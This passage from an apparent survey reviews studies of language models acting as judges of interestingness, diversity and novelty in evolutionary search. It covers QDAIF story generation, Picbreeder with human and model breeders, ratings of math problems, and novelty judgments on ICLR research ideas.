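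The judge's contribution is also unclear, because the ablation removed both the judge and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt. In a training run that the paper describes in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected only one. If that run is typical, most of the benefit may come from asking the generator for interesting tasks.

The team ran a study with 50 people on the system's automatic test of whether the robot had completed a task. Participants agreed with the test 72.7% of the time, and the disagreements add noise to the count of learned tasks. The study offers no evidence on whether people found the tasks interesting.

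### Novelty checks as filters

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use a similar check to find out what a language model can do. One model, the "scientist", generates families of tasks and writes the code to score them, and a second model, the "subject", attempts them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. For each proposal, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist judges whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them.

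Of 5,000 proposals, 1,330 (about 27%) passed the check. Around 20% were still passing at the end of the run, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not yet exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. A lenient judge could also explain this. The check compares a proposal only with its nearest neighbours, so a judge that accepts small differences would keep passing proposals for as long as the scientist could produce slight variations.

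In a survey of people, participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They largely agreed with the automatic scoring of GPT-4o's answers, though less so on tasks they rated very difficult. They were not asked whether the tasks were new, so the figure of 1,330 still depends on one model's judgment.

A novelty judge's task is less demanding when the search also has a scorer. The system in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which did no better than simple baselines in the 20-dollar experiments, filters new programs for novelty before running them. It compares code embeddings to find programs that look like near copies of stored ones, and a language model then decides whether the differences matter.

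When this judge is wrong, the search only loses one proposal or wastes one evaluation, because the scorer still rates each program. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with embeddings suggest that embeddings might catch simple repeats, while the model handles cases that depend on what the code does.

The paper reports that the whole system needs far fewer samples than earlier ones. But the system also has a new way of choosing parents and a method for learning which language models to call, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

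### A judge for quality and kind

A judge has the most influence on the search when it replaces the scorer entirely. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to creative writing and used a language model both to rate each text's quality and to assign it to a cell. QD-LLM later outperformed this method, QDAIF, on Python problems.

One of the tasks was to write short stories about a spy and a politician. To rate a story, the system asks a model whether it is a good story on this topic and tells it to answer "yes" or "no". The score, from 0 to 1, depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer, so two stories that would both get a "yes" can still have different scores.

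The system places stories in cells in the same way. The probabilities of the answers "romance" and "horror" give a story's position on a line between the two genres. The line has 20 cells, which are narrower toward the ends. The last cell runs from 0.995 to 1, while one nearer the middle runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Bradley and colleagues chose these widths because equal steps in probability didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, and the uneven cells came closer to how people perceive the differences.

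New stories come from crossover by continuation, with stories from the archive as the parents. The judge alone determines which stories the archive keeps.

The team also evolved written opinions about eating vegetables, with cells that ran from negative to positive, and stories with happy or tragic endings. The hardest task combined genre and ending on a grid of 100 cells. Each method had five runs of 2,000 texts each.

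The comparison included four controls:

- sampling again and again from a prompt with three fixed examples
- the same prompt with the examples in random order
- adding every new text to a growing pool of examples without any selection
- keeping a pool of the 100 texts that the judge rated highest

QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all of these methods on every task. Selecting for quality alone wasn't reliably better than sampling from a fixed prompt, so the cells seem to matter. Novelty search did better when it used the same judged traits. On the hardest task, a version that also required a minimum quality eventually scored within QDAIF's range, though it took longer and varied more between runs.

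The judge that guided the search also produced all of these QD scores. QDAIF works to raise this judge's ratings in these cells throughout its run, while most of the controls don't. A higher score therefore shows that the search works as an optimiser, but only readers can judge whether the stories are better.

### What readers thought

Unlike most work on judges inside a search, the study by Bradley and colleagues included human ratings. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and classified it as, for example, romance, horror or neutral. The raters were co-authors and selected colleagues, and they didn't know which method had produced each text.

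For each method, the team selected some of the best texts from the run with the median QD score. They calculated a human QD score from the ratings, which is higher when a set has good texts of every kind the rater could identify. The results are averages over the opinions and the two simpler story tasks.

| Method | Human QD score | Average quality (1–5) | Judge and people agree on kind | The two people agree |
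|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% | 67% |
| Growing pool | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% | 60% |
| Quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |

QDAIF scored clearly higher than the fixed prompt on the judge's ratings, but the two were nearly tied on the human ratings, at 0.772 and 0.767, and readers gave the fixed prompt's texts a higher average quality. The fixed prompt uses no evolution, only repeated sampling with three hand-written examples. QDAIF still had a clear lead over the other three controls, but even that lead is uncertain because there were so few texts and raters.

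The judge recognised kinds of text better than this comparison might suggest, though it seems to be worse at judging quality. Over the whole study, it agreed with a given rater 73% of the time. When both raters gave the same label, it agreed with them 82% of the time, and when that label wasn't "neutral", 95% of the time. So most of the disagreements were over texts that people also found hard to classify.

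### Where the judge and the readers part ways

In two of the follow-up experiments in Bradley and colleagues' paper, people noticed differences that the judge did not detect. In one, the search began with texts that the model wrote from scratch instead of hand-written examples. The judge's QD scores did not differ clearly between the two starting points, but the human QD score was 0.383 without the examples and 0.772 with them.

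The other experiment varied the size of the model that wrote the stories. The average human rating rose from 3.43 with 13 billion parameters to 3.60 with 30 billion and 4.03 with 70 billion. But the largest model had the lowest QD score from the judge, so choosing a model by that score alone would have meant rejecting the one whose stories people rated highest.

The team suspects that gaming of the judge is part of the problem. The judge's ratings mostly correlated with the human ratings, but the correlation dropped for texts that the judge rated between 0.995 and 1. This matters because each cell keeps only its highest-rated text, so the search pushes texts toward the top of the scale, where the judge is less reliable. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models as judges, in the hope that they would make different mistakes.

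Despite its flaws, the language-model judge did better than embeddings when the team compared the two on opinions about vegetables. The embedding version rated a text by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the search produced texts that closely resembled this phrase. Two people rated the results. Their ratings sometimes differed by more than a point, but the average was higher with the language-model judge in all four versions of the search that the team tried (1.7 to 4.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 with embeddings). Because people did the rating, this is better evidence for the judge than any of the QD scores.

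Another limitation is that a person still has to choose the traits. When the team sorted the spy stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many concentrated on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. A writer would care about that interaction, but none of the traits measured it.

### Poems on request

Bradley and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write and judge poems, which were sorted into 25 cells by combining five genres with five tones. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. QDAIF scored 130 after 200 poems. Rewriting the same starting poem 200 times scored 99, and asking for 200 poems without guidance scored 76.

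QDAIF left some cells empty, including those for limericks, so the team changed the mutation prompt to name a random target genre and tone. They compared this improved version with a much simpler method that asks GPT-4 for a new poem in a random genre and tone, without using a parent poem. The two methods had similar QD scores, and evolution did better only with an older version of GPT-4.

As in the equal-budget experiments, a large part of the benefit comes from the list of cells when people can write it in advance and the model can fill the cells on request. Rewriting still lets a new poem keep some of its parent's imagery, an advantage the QD score doesn't measure.

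### Learning from people what counts as different

Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to show flaws once a system optimises for its verdicts, for instance if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting. They propose to keep correcting the judge with new human feedback. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses human feedback to measure difference. Its method, QDHF, does this without prompting a language model for a judgement or needing anyone to name the traits.

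QDHF learns from comparisons in which an evaluator looks at three candidates and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. It describes each candidate by a short list of numbers, which serve as the candidate's traits in MAP-Elites. It then adjusts how it computes these numbers until the distances between candidates fit the evaluator's answers.

Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the three lists, and suppose the evaluator finds the second candidate more similar to the first. Training then reduces the penalty

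max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two lists and m is a fixed margin. If m is 0.5 and the two distances are 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. The order of the distances is already right, but the difference between them is too small. Once the third candidate has moved to a distance of at least 0.9, the penalty is zero and this answer has no further effect.

The first comparisons involve random candidates, most of which are bad, and traits that distinguish bad candidates from each other may be useless for good ones. During the search, QDHF therefore collects new comparisons of candidates from the current archive, updates the traits, and sorts the archive into cells again. OMNI's judge, by contrast, kept making the same mistake about synonyms until a researcher rewrote its prompt.

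Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a robot arm, a maze and an image generator. The first two domains already have good hand-written traits to compare the learned traits with, such as the position of the arm's tip. QDHF matched searches that used the hand-written traits and did better than methods that derive traits from the data without feedback. With the image generator, it produced more varied images, and people in user studies preferred its results.

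This approach needs a steady supply of comparisons. Ding and colleagues note that these can also come from a formula or an AI system, which would make them much cheaper. The learned traits would then reflect how that system judges similarity, and someone would have to check its judgments against people's, as with any other judge.

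## Comparisons with people: ratings of problems and choices of images

The simplest way to compare a model's judgment with people's is to have both rate the same items. A more demanding test is to have the model take a person's place in guiding a search, then compare the results with those of a search guided by people. So far, models' ratings of mathematics problems have come close to people's, but searches guided by a model have not matched one guided by people.

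### Eighteen mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online for *A Matter of Interest*, all with some college mathematics, to rate problems from American school competitions. They told people who didn't find such problems interesting not to take part. Each participant saw 10 problems, had to think about each for at least a minute, and then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100.

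The team used 18 problems: eight from the competitions, a variant they wrote of each, and two controls that everyone saw. One competition problem asks for the 10th number a boy says when counting backward by sevens from 100, and its variant asks for the 5th. The controls were a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?". The team excluded anyone who rated that sum above 90 for interest.

Twelve language models received nearly the same instructions and rated each problem up to 20 times. For each model, the team calculated R², the squared correlation between the model's average rating of each problem and the average human rating. R² is 1 if the two sets of averages have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, and models from the French company Mistral had the highest values.

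The best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as one group of people predicted another's. When the team repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves' averages, the R² was 0.72.

A model that scores 0.78 against the full group of raters isn't necessarily better at this than people, because the figure of 0.72 for people compares two halves of the group. Each half has only half the raters, so its averages are noisier than the full group's. If two halves agree at 0.72, the standard correction for sample size implies that a perfect judge would reach about 0.92 against the full group. The 0.72 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

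The 18 problems were also fairly easy to rank. Almost anyone would expect people to find 28 + 13 duller than a system of equations, and in a set this small, a few extreme problems can raise R² a lot.

### What the averages hide

R² compares only averages. To compare whole sets of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 all three times. The averages are the same, but two of the three ratings have to move by 30 points, so the distance is 20.

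Nine of the 12 models differed from people by 18 to 22 points, while two halves of the human sample differed from each other by 9.5 points. The table lists some of the models and shows how closely their ratings of interest followed their ratings of difficulty.

| Rater | Distance from people's ratings | R² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (half against half) | 0.47 |
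| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

The closest model, Mistral 7B, is one of the smallest and oldest. Its ratings may vary more from inconsistency than from a range of tastes, because its distance rose to 19.0 at a lower temperature, which makes a model's answers less random.

It is also a little unfair to expect one model to reproduce the variety of a crowd, since one person who rated the same problem 20 times would presumably give a narrow range of answers too. The narrow range becomes a problem when a single model is used in place of a whole population of people, as in most of the searches in the previous section.

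Several models together can do better. The team tried every possible group of two or more of the 12, and the best group, three Mistral models and o3, was 9.07 points from people, about as close as people were to each other. The distance hardly changed (9.13) when the team chose the group on some problems and tested it on others, which suggests that the result wasn't just luck from choosing among more than 4,000 groups. Pooling similar models, such as GPT-5 and o3, doesn't help; that pair was still 20.6 points from people.

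A judge that rates harder problems as more interesting will keep pushing a search toward harder problems. In the four reasoning models that Mishra and colleagues tested besides GPT-5, the R² between interest and difficulty ratings was about 0.9 or more. Among people, it averaged 0.47 and varied widely from person to person.

The true gap may be smaller than it appears. The human figure comes from individuals who each rated a problem once, whereas the models' figures appear to come from averages over many answers. Averaging reduces noise, which raises a correlation even if the underlying taste is the same.

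To explore the reasons behind the ratings, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important each of 11 qualities, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, was in making a problem interesting. The competitors' answers covered the whole scale, from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two points of the scale for any given quality. Again, part of this difference in spread comes from comparing 48 people with one model.

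The competitors also rated some Olympiad problems and chose reasons for each rating from a list. The reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, an elegant solution, and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. Difficulty wasn't on the list, so these answers can't show how much it mattered to them. Most problems had only one or two raters, too few to compare people with models problem by problem.

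### Newer models and new board games

In the table above, the more capable models are not the closest to people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people read the rules and, before playing, judged how fair or how fun a game would be. About 20 people rated each game on each question.

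Reasoning models generally matched people's ratings of fun better than other models did, but the more advanced ones weren't consistently closer. Collins and colleagues also looked at the written reasoning of six models. Challenge came up in at least 95% of it, and novelty in 48% to 74%.

Fairness judgments can be checked against the outcome of perfect play, which the team could estimate for 78 games. GPT-5's predictions matched those outcomes with an R² of 0.82, against 0.71 for o3 and 0.62 for people. But o3 matched the human answers better than GPT-5 did, so the more accurate model was a worse guide to what beginners think of a game. The same may be true of fun and interest, if they depend partly on how a problem looks to someone who can't yet solve it.

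### Problems written by models

People had written or adapted all 18 mathematics problems. In a search, the judge mostly evaluates candidates written by a model, so Mishra and colleagues ran a second, smaller study with model-written candidates.

Three models each wrote 30 competition problems. The team removed 12 invalid ones, all by Mistral 7B, and 30 new participants rated 24 of the rest. Each problem received 15 ratings. Participants liked many of the problems, and their favourite, with an average rating of 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose odd-position digits have the same sum as their even-position digits. Each model's problems averaged between 59 and 63.

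The models' ratings of these problems agreed poorly with the human ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.336 (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The models that had matched people best on the human-written problems did no better here.

Several things could explain the drop. Each problem had only fifteen raters, and the human averages were uncertain by roughly 8 to 15 points in each direction. No problem was as obviously dull as 28 + 13, which may have left less variation to predict, although the averages still ranged from 44 to 83. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the problems were of a different kind, because text embeddings put model-written and human-written problems in separate clusters.

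The first two explanations would excuse the models' performance in this study, but they don't help anyone running a search, because late in a search the candidates also come from a model and the obviously dull ones are gone. An R² of 0.78 on a varied set of human problems could therefore be a poor guide to how well the same judge would choose between two decent candidates.

### Choosing between photographs

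Picking the better of two items is closer to what a search does than rating items one by one. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tried both methods with 1,000 photographs from Flickr.

When Abdullahu and Grabner asked people and GPT-4o about a single photograph, "Is this image interesting?", both said yes to almost everything. The researchers think that anyone asked this question looks for something interesting and finds it. A judge that gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each candidate may therefore filter out very little.

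Abdullahu and Grabner then made 2,500 random pairs of photographs and asked five people which one in each pair was more interesting. They gave GPT-4o each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. In 36% of the pairs it chose whichever photograph came second both times, so they discarded those pairs because the answer depended on the order and not the pictures.

On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 73.8% when at least four of the five people made the same choice and 56.5% when they were more evenly split. People earned one cent per comparison, so some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness.

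The team also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. After the team discarded pairs with the order problem, 116 remained, and all eight personas gave the same answer on each pair.

### Picbreeder

The best-known search steered by people is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images from 2007 until around 2016. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe how a user saw 15 images at a time and selected one or more that appealed. The site then produced 15 new images from the selected ones by mutation and crossover, and the user chose again. Users could publish an image they were happy with, and anyone else could *branch* it, which meant starting a new session from that image.

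A small neural network generated each image by calculating the colour of every point from its position and its distance from the centre. Mutations changed the strengths of the network's connections or added new parts, so images could become more complex over time. The networks combined simple mathematical functions, some symmetrical and some repeating, which made symmetry and repetition easy to evolve.

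Branching let the search continue long after any one person would have lost patience. By 2010 users had published more than 7,500 images, and 88.1% of them began as branches of another image. The average published image took about 20 generations in its own session, or 151 counting the sessions of its ancestors.

One lineage led to an image of a skull in 74 generations. Its earlier stages looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and none of the users who picked them could have known where they would lead. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve the skull again with the same algorithm, but with a program choosing the images most similar to it. None of the 20 runs produced the skull, although each lasted 30,000 generations and had 150 images per generation instead of 15. An image of an eye, which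 had originally taken 12 generations, appeared in one run of 20, after 4,840 generations.

This is the same problem as the dead end in the robot maze, since the steps that lead to a skull don't look like one. But the experiment provides little evidence about how good people are at reaching a target. Nobody on Picbreeder was trying to make that skull, and Woolley and Stanley think a person who tried to evolve it again from scratch would almost certainly fail.

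*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2013), a later experiment with the mazes, gives better evidence that people can recognise promising candidates. A person watched the robots' behaviour and chose the ones worth pursuing, and novelty search then produced new variations of them. This combination reached the goal three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. The person could also use an ordinary search for the goal when it seemed useful, so their choices of robots may not account for all of the speedup.

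### A model in the breeder's seat

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At the start of a session, the model sees 100 images from the archive, split equally among five categories: top-rated, new and well rated, often branched, recent, and random. This mix is similar to the one on the old home page. The model branches one of these images or starts from scratch. It then chooses parents from 15 images at a time, as a human user would, and can also switch colour on or off and set the mutation strength. After 20 generations it publishes one image with a title. Ten sessions run in parallel, and fresh copies of the model rate the images. A run lasts 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated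 each setting six times.

The fixed length was a concession. When the model could publish whenever it liked, it did so almost at once and ended the session, often with a slight variation on something it had already published. (Human sessions averaged 22 generations, though half of them lasted 11 or fewer.)

For comparison, the team had the ancestry of 9,758 images published by people, a dataset they took from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They also ran a version in which a program made every choice at random. They compared the archives on four measures:

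- *Semantic recall* takes the names of 1,824 everyday objects and asks how closely the best image in the archive matches each one.
- *Visual coverage* picks 100 images that are as different as possible and measures how large a circle around each must be for the circles to include the whole archive. A larger value means a more varied archive.
- *Semantic coverage* does the same with a one-sentence caption of each image.
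- *Tree balance* is low when most of the archive descends from a few favourites and high when the family tree branches evenly.

Tree balance is the only measure that doesn't depend on an AI model. The first two measures use a model's embeddings, and the captions for semantic coverage come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that did the breeding. Earle and colleagues did not ask people to compare the archives, though they suggest it as a next step.

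In the table, the standard model setting has no random choices and no personas, and the model remembers one previous step.

| Who chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random program | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
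| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, remembers 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model, remembers whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, the model's recall was closer to people's than to the random program's, so its images resembled recognisable things. It matched the random program on both measures of variety. Its tree balance was by far the lowest because it kept branching from the same few images, and one archive filled with foxes and fishbones.

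The comparison on recall somewhat favors the model, because its instructions begin with the goal of evolving images that resemble familiar real-world objects, which is exactly what recall measures. Picbreeder's users had no such goal. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much these numbers would change with different users.

Using a more capable model did not fix the problem. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms, while two small open models ended up with only noise.

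### Random choices, memory and personas

The team then changed the set-up in three ways, hoping to bring the model's archive closer to the human one.

They first replaced some of the model's choices of parents with random ones. When a quarter of the choices were random, both kinds of coverage rose and recall didn't fall. Above that level, the images became harder to recognise. Even when every choice of parents was random and the model decided only which images to branch and how to rate them, recall (0.082) was slightly above that of the fully random program. But random choices did little to improve tree balance, and the model kept choosing some images more often than others however varied the archive became.

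Memory had a less regular effect. With no memory, the model published the same image over and over, and a memory of one step prevented much of this. A memory of 10 steps made both recall and variety worse, and several of those archives filled with nearly identical images of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that reading its own earlier reasons makes a model more likely to repeat them. Variety recovered when the memory covered the whole session, but in those runs the model was also told to explain how each published image differed from the archive, which may be why variety recovered.

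Personas had the largest effect. Another model wrote 1,000 short character traits, such as "You are searching for the specific yellow of a lemon rind", and each session began with one of them. Many of these traits describe something to look for in a picture, unlike the ages and continents, which made no difference to which photographs GPT-4o preferred.

With only 10 personas, each one tended to stay in its own small part of the archive. For example, a persona that liked terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000 personas, each one rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 images on offer, so it usually had to build on another persona's. Visual coverage came close to the human level, and semantic coverage passed it.

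A person looking at the archive wouldn't call this a success, though, because between 10% and 20% of the images were dense grey patterns that don't depict anything. These patterns hardly appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues think they may be *adversarial* images, which set off strong responses in a model without looking like anything to a person. If so, they would attract a wide range of captions, which would raise semantic coverage. The score of 0.734 is therefore weak evidence that the model matched people, especially as the captions came from the breeding model itself.

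### Two ways to reach a car

Earle and colleagues also compared the ancestors of two similar images of a car. The human line went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then the car. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and finally the car.

They chose this pair as an illustration, and one pair can't show what the average lineage looks like. But it fits their general impression that people took larger steps between published images and ended up with sharper images. After the model identified a car seat, it stayed with cars. Its path looks like the ones Woolley and Stanley's program took toward the eye, where each step already resembled the result.

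### Appeal and promise

The studies used different models and different material, so the close match with people's ratings and the poorer archive may not be comparable results. But there are good reasons to expect a gap between matching people's ratings and producing a good archive, even with one model and one kind of item.

A rating measures how appealing an item is now, but a search should also take into account how promising it is, meaning what its descendants might become. Picbreeder's data suggest that appeal and promise are only loosely related. The site had 763 top-rated images, about a tenth of the total. They had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, or about 280 in all. So only about 37% of the top-rated images had a top-rated parent, and a search that bred only from top-rated images would have lost the other 63%.

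Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but about four times as many users branched them, partly because the front page displayed them. It's quite possible that a top-rated image was hardly a better parent than any other and just had more chances.

An image may not contain the information a breeder needs. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the usual way to draw the Picbreeder skull exactly. Any judge that sees only pictures would have to rate the two skulls the same. But when the team varied single connections in each network, the Picbreeder network produced sensible variations, such as a skull with its mouth open, while the second network's skull tended to fall apart, so the Picbreeder skull is clearly the better parent. Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull that a model had bred and got smooth changes, but no feature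 as clear as an opening mouth.

The spread of human ratings also matters more in a search than in a comparison of averages, because one user is enough to continue an image's line. The doughnut and the dish on the way to the skull each needed only one user to branch them. Suppose most users have little interest in an image, but 2% like it enough to branch it. If 100 users see it, the chance that at least one branches it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A judge that perfectly predicts the average rating would put this image near the bottom every time, and its line would end.

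Repetition makes this worse. One person's odd preference affects only that person's sessions, and other users have different preferences, but a single model applies the same preference in all 2,000 sessions. Even a slight preference for foxes can then fill an archive with them. This kind of error is very hard to see in a rating study, where it might lower R² by a few hundredths. Something similar may have happened with the evolved stories and opinions in the previous section, which readers liked no better than texts from a fixed prompt.

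Still, the variety of the crowd can't be the whole explanation, because a few users produced much of Picbreeder's output. By 2010 one user had published more than 2,500 of the 7,500 images, and the ten most active users accounted for over half of the top-rated ones. These few people, each working alone for long stretches, evidently produced a lot of variety.

The human users may have been willing to change their minds. Secretan and colleagues note that a user might set out to breed an insect, see something unexpected and follow that instead. Gemini was told to aim for a familiar object in every generation, and a half-formed frog that is turning into something else doesn't serve that goal well. All of the model's sessions, with or without personas, included this instruction, so the experiments can't show how much of its narrowness came from the model and how much from the prompt.

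## Tests against expert labels: novelty of research ideas

People can easily be mistaken about whether a research idea is new, since someone may have published it 20 years ago under another name. This kind of mistake isn't really possible when they say which of two photographs interests them more. To judge novelty, a model has to know or search the relevant literature, and then decide how much overlap with earlier work is too much.

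Automated research systems already depend on such judgments. *The AI Scientist*, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results, has a model search for related papers. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the model is told to call an idea novel if it has searched enough and found no paper that overlaps significantly. AI Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, discards those it judges to be old in a quick first review, so nobody sees the ones it wrongly rejects. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that this review relies only on what the model learned in training.

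### Labels from peer reviews

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested novelty judges against expert reviewers' opinions of submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A language model extracted every passage in which a reviewer explicitly called a paper's contribution new or not new. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

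A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with an average rating in the bottom tenth of its area. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, with experimental results removed.

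These ideas come from opposite extremes, so a good judge should find them easy to tell apart. The judges couldn't have relied on memory, because all six had training cut-offs before the submission deadline and the reviews came out later still. However, the novel papers were also the highly rated ones, so a judge that recognised strong papers would score well without assessing novelty.

To test the judges on model-written ideas too, the team built another pool of less novel ideas by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the name of a research area and asking it for a novel idea. The model wrote each of the 154 ideas in one attempt, without access to the literature.

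### One change of wording

The judges were three Claude models and three GPT models. In the paired format, the judge chose the more novel of two ideas from the same research area. It judged each pair six times, three in each order, and the idea with more votes won. An even split counted as a wrong answer.

The standard prompt told the judge to act as a senior reviewer. It defined novelty and warned against giving credit for stringing common methods together. The team also tried three much shorter prompts:

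- *Reviewers' choice* says that conference reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel.
- *Reviewers' ranking* says that reviewers judged one idea more novel than the other, and asks which.
- *Plain question* doesn't mention reviewers and just asks which idea is novel.

The table shows the percentage of 154 pairs that each judge got right. In the first column, both ideas in each pair came from people. In the other columns, one of the two came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

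| Judge | Standard, both human | Standard | Reviewers' choice | Reviewers' ranking | Plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 40 | 60 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 63 | 92 | 60 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 86 | 100 | 79 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 63 | 79 | 51 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 76 | 82 | 59 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 78 | 94 | 60 | 41 |

With the standard prompt, five of the six judges did worse when a model had written one of the ideas. On these pairs, GPT-5.4 was right 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned the reviewers' choice and 41% when it didn't. Without that mention, it chose the human idea 63 times and the generated one 76 times, with 15 ties.

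Testing the judges on human papers would not have revealed this. On those pairs, the same change of wording lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21, so GPT-5.4 appeared less sensitive to wording.

Mentioning the reviewers' choice may help for the wrong reason, by leading the judge to look for the abstract that resembles a real conference paper. That abstract is always the right answer when the other one is generated. When both ideas came from people, each judge's score with this prompt was within 4 points of its score with the standard prompt, as this explanation would predict. But writing style can't fully explain the effect, because the gap between the two prompts grew to 68 points for GPT-5.4 when the team rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism.

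### Single verdicts

In the other format, the judge sees one idea and decides whether it is novel enough for a top conference. The team scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which is the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, "novel" and "not novel". The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of ideas deserving the label that receive it. A perfect score is 100.

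With the standard prompt, the six judges scored between 61 and 81 on human ideas. Removing the warnings about trivial combinations and other common mistakes raised GPT-5.4's score from 67 to 77 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 81 to 74. A prompt change that improves one judge may therefore make another worse.

In the paired format, removing the same warnings hurt every judge's performance when one of the two ideas was generated. This may be because generated ideas more often string together familiar methods, which is what the warnings were about. Overall, paired verdicts were steadier than single ones on human ideas but not on generated ideas.

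Sternlicht and colleagues also simulated a common use of novelty judges, deciding which of two systems has better ideas. They paired 154 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with 154 from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger model's idea won in 38% of pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the reviewers' choice prompt. Ties count as losses for the stronger model, so 38% doesn't necessarily mean that the weaker model won. But a researcher who used only one of these prompts could have reported a clear advantage for the stronger model or none, depending on the prompt.

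### Are generated ideas always less novel?

Nobody reviewed the 154 generated ideas, so their labels are assumptions. The labels in the paired test are correct only if every generated idea is less novel than the human idea it is paired with. The labels for single verdicts require the stronger assumption that none of the generated ideas is novel enough for a top conference.

The team made the assumption as safe as they could by comparing papers that reviewers had unanimously praised with single attempts from an older model. They also had a computer science professor judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The pairs were all 21 that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly with the standard prompt, four it had judged wrongly with ideas from a different generator, and five it had judged correctly. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated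 ideas novel.

The expert's agreement with all 30 labels is better evidence than it would be for 30 random pairs, because most of these pairs were ones where the labels seemed most doubtful. If one in ten of them had been mislabeled, a perfect expert would have had about a 4% chance of agreeing with every label. But only one person did the check, spending about ten minutes on each pair and following the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about combinations of common methods. The assumption also gets weaker as generators improve, as the team acknowledges.

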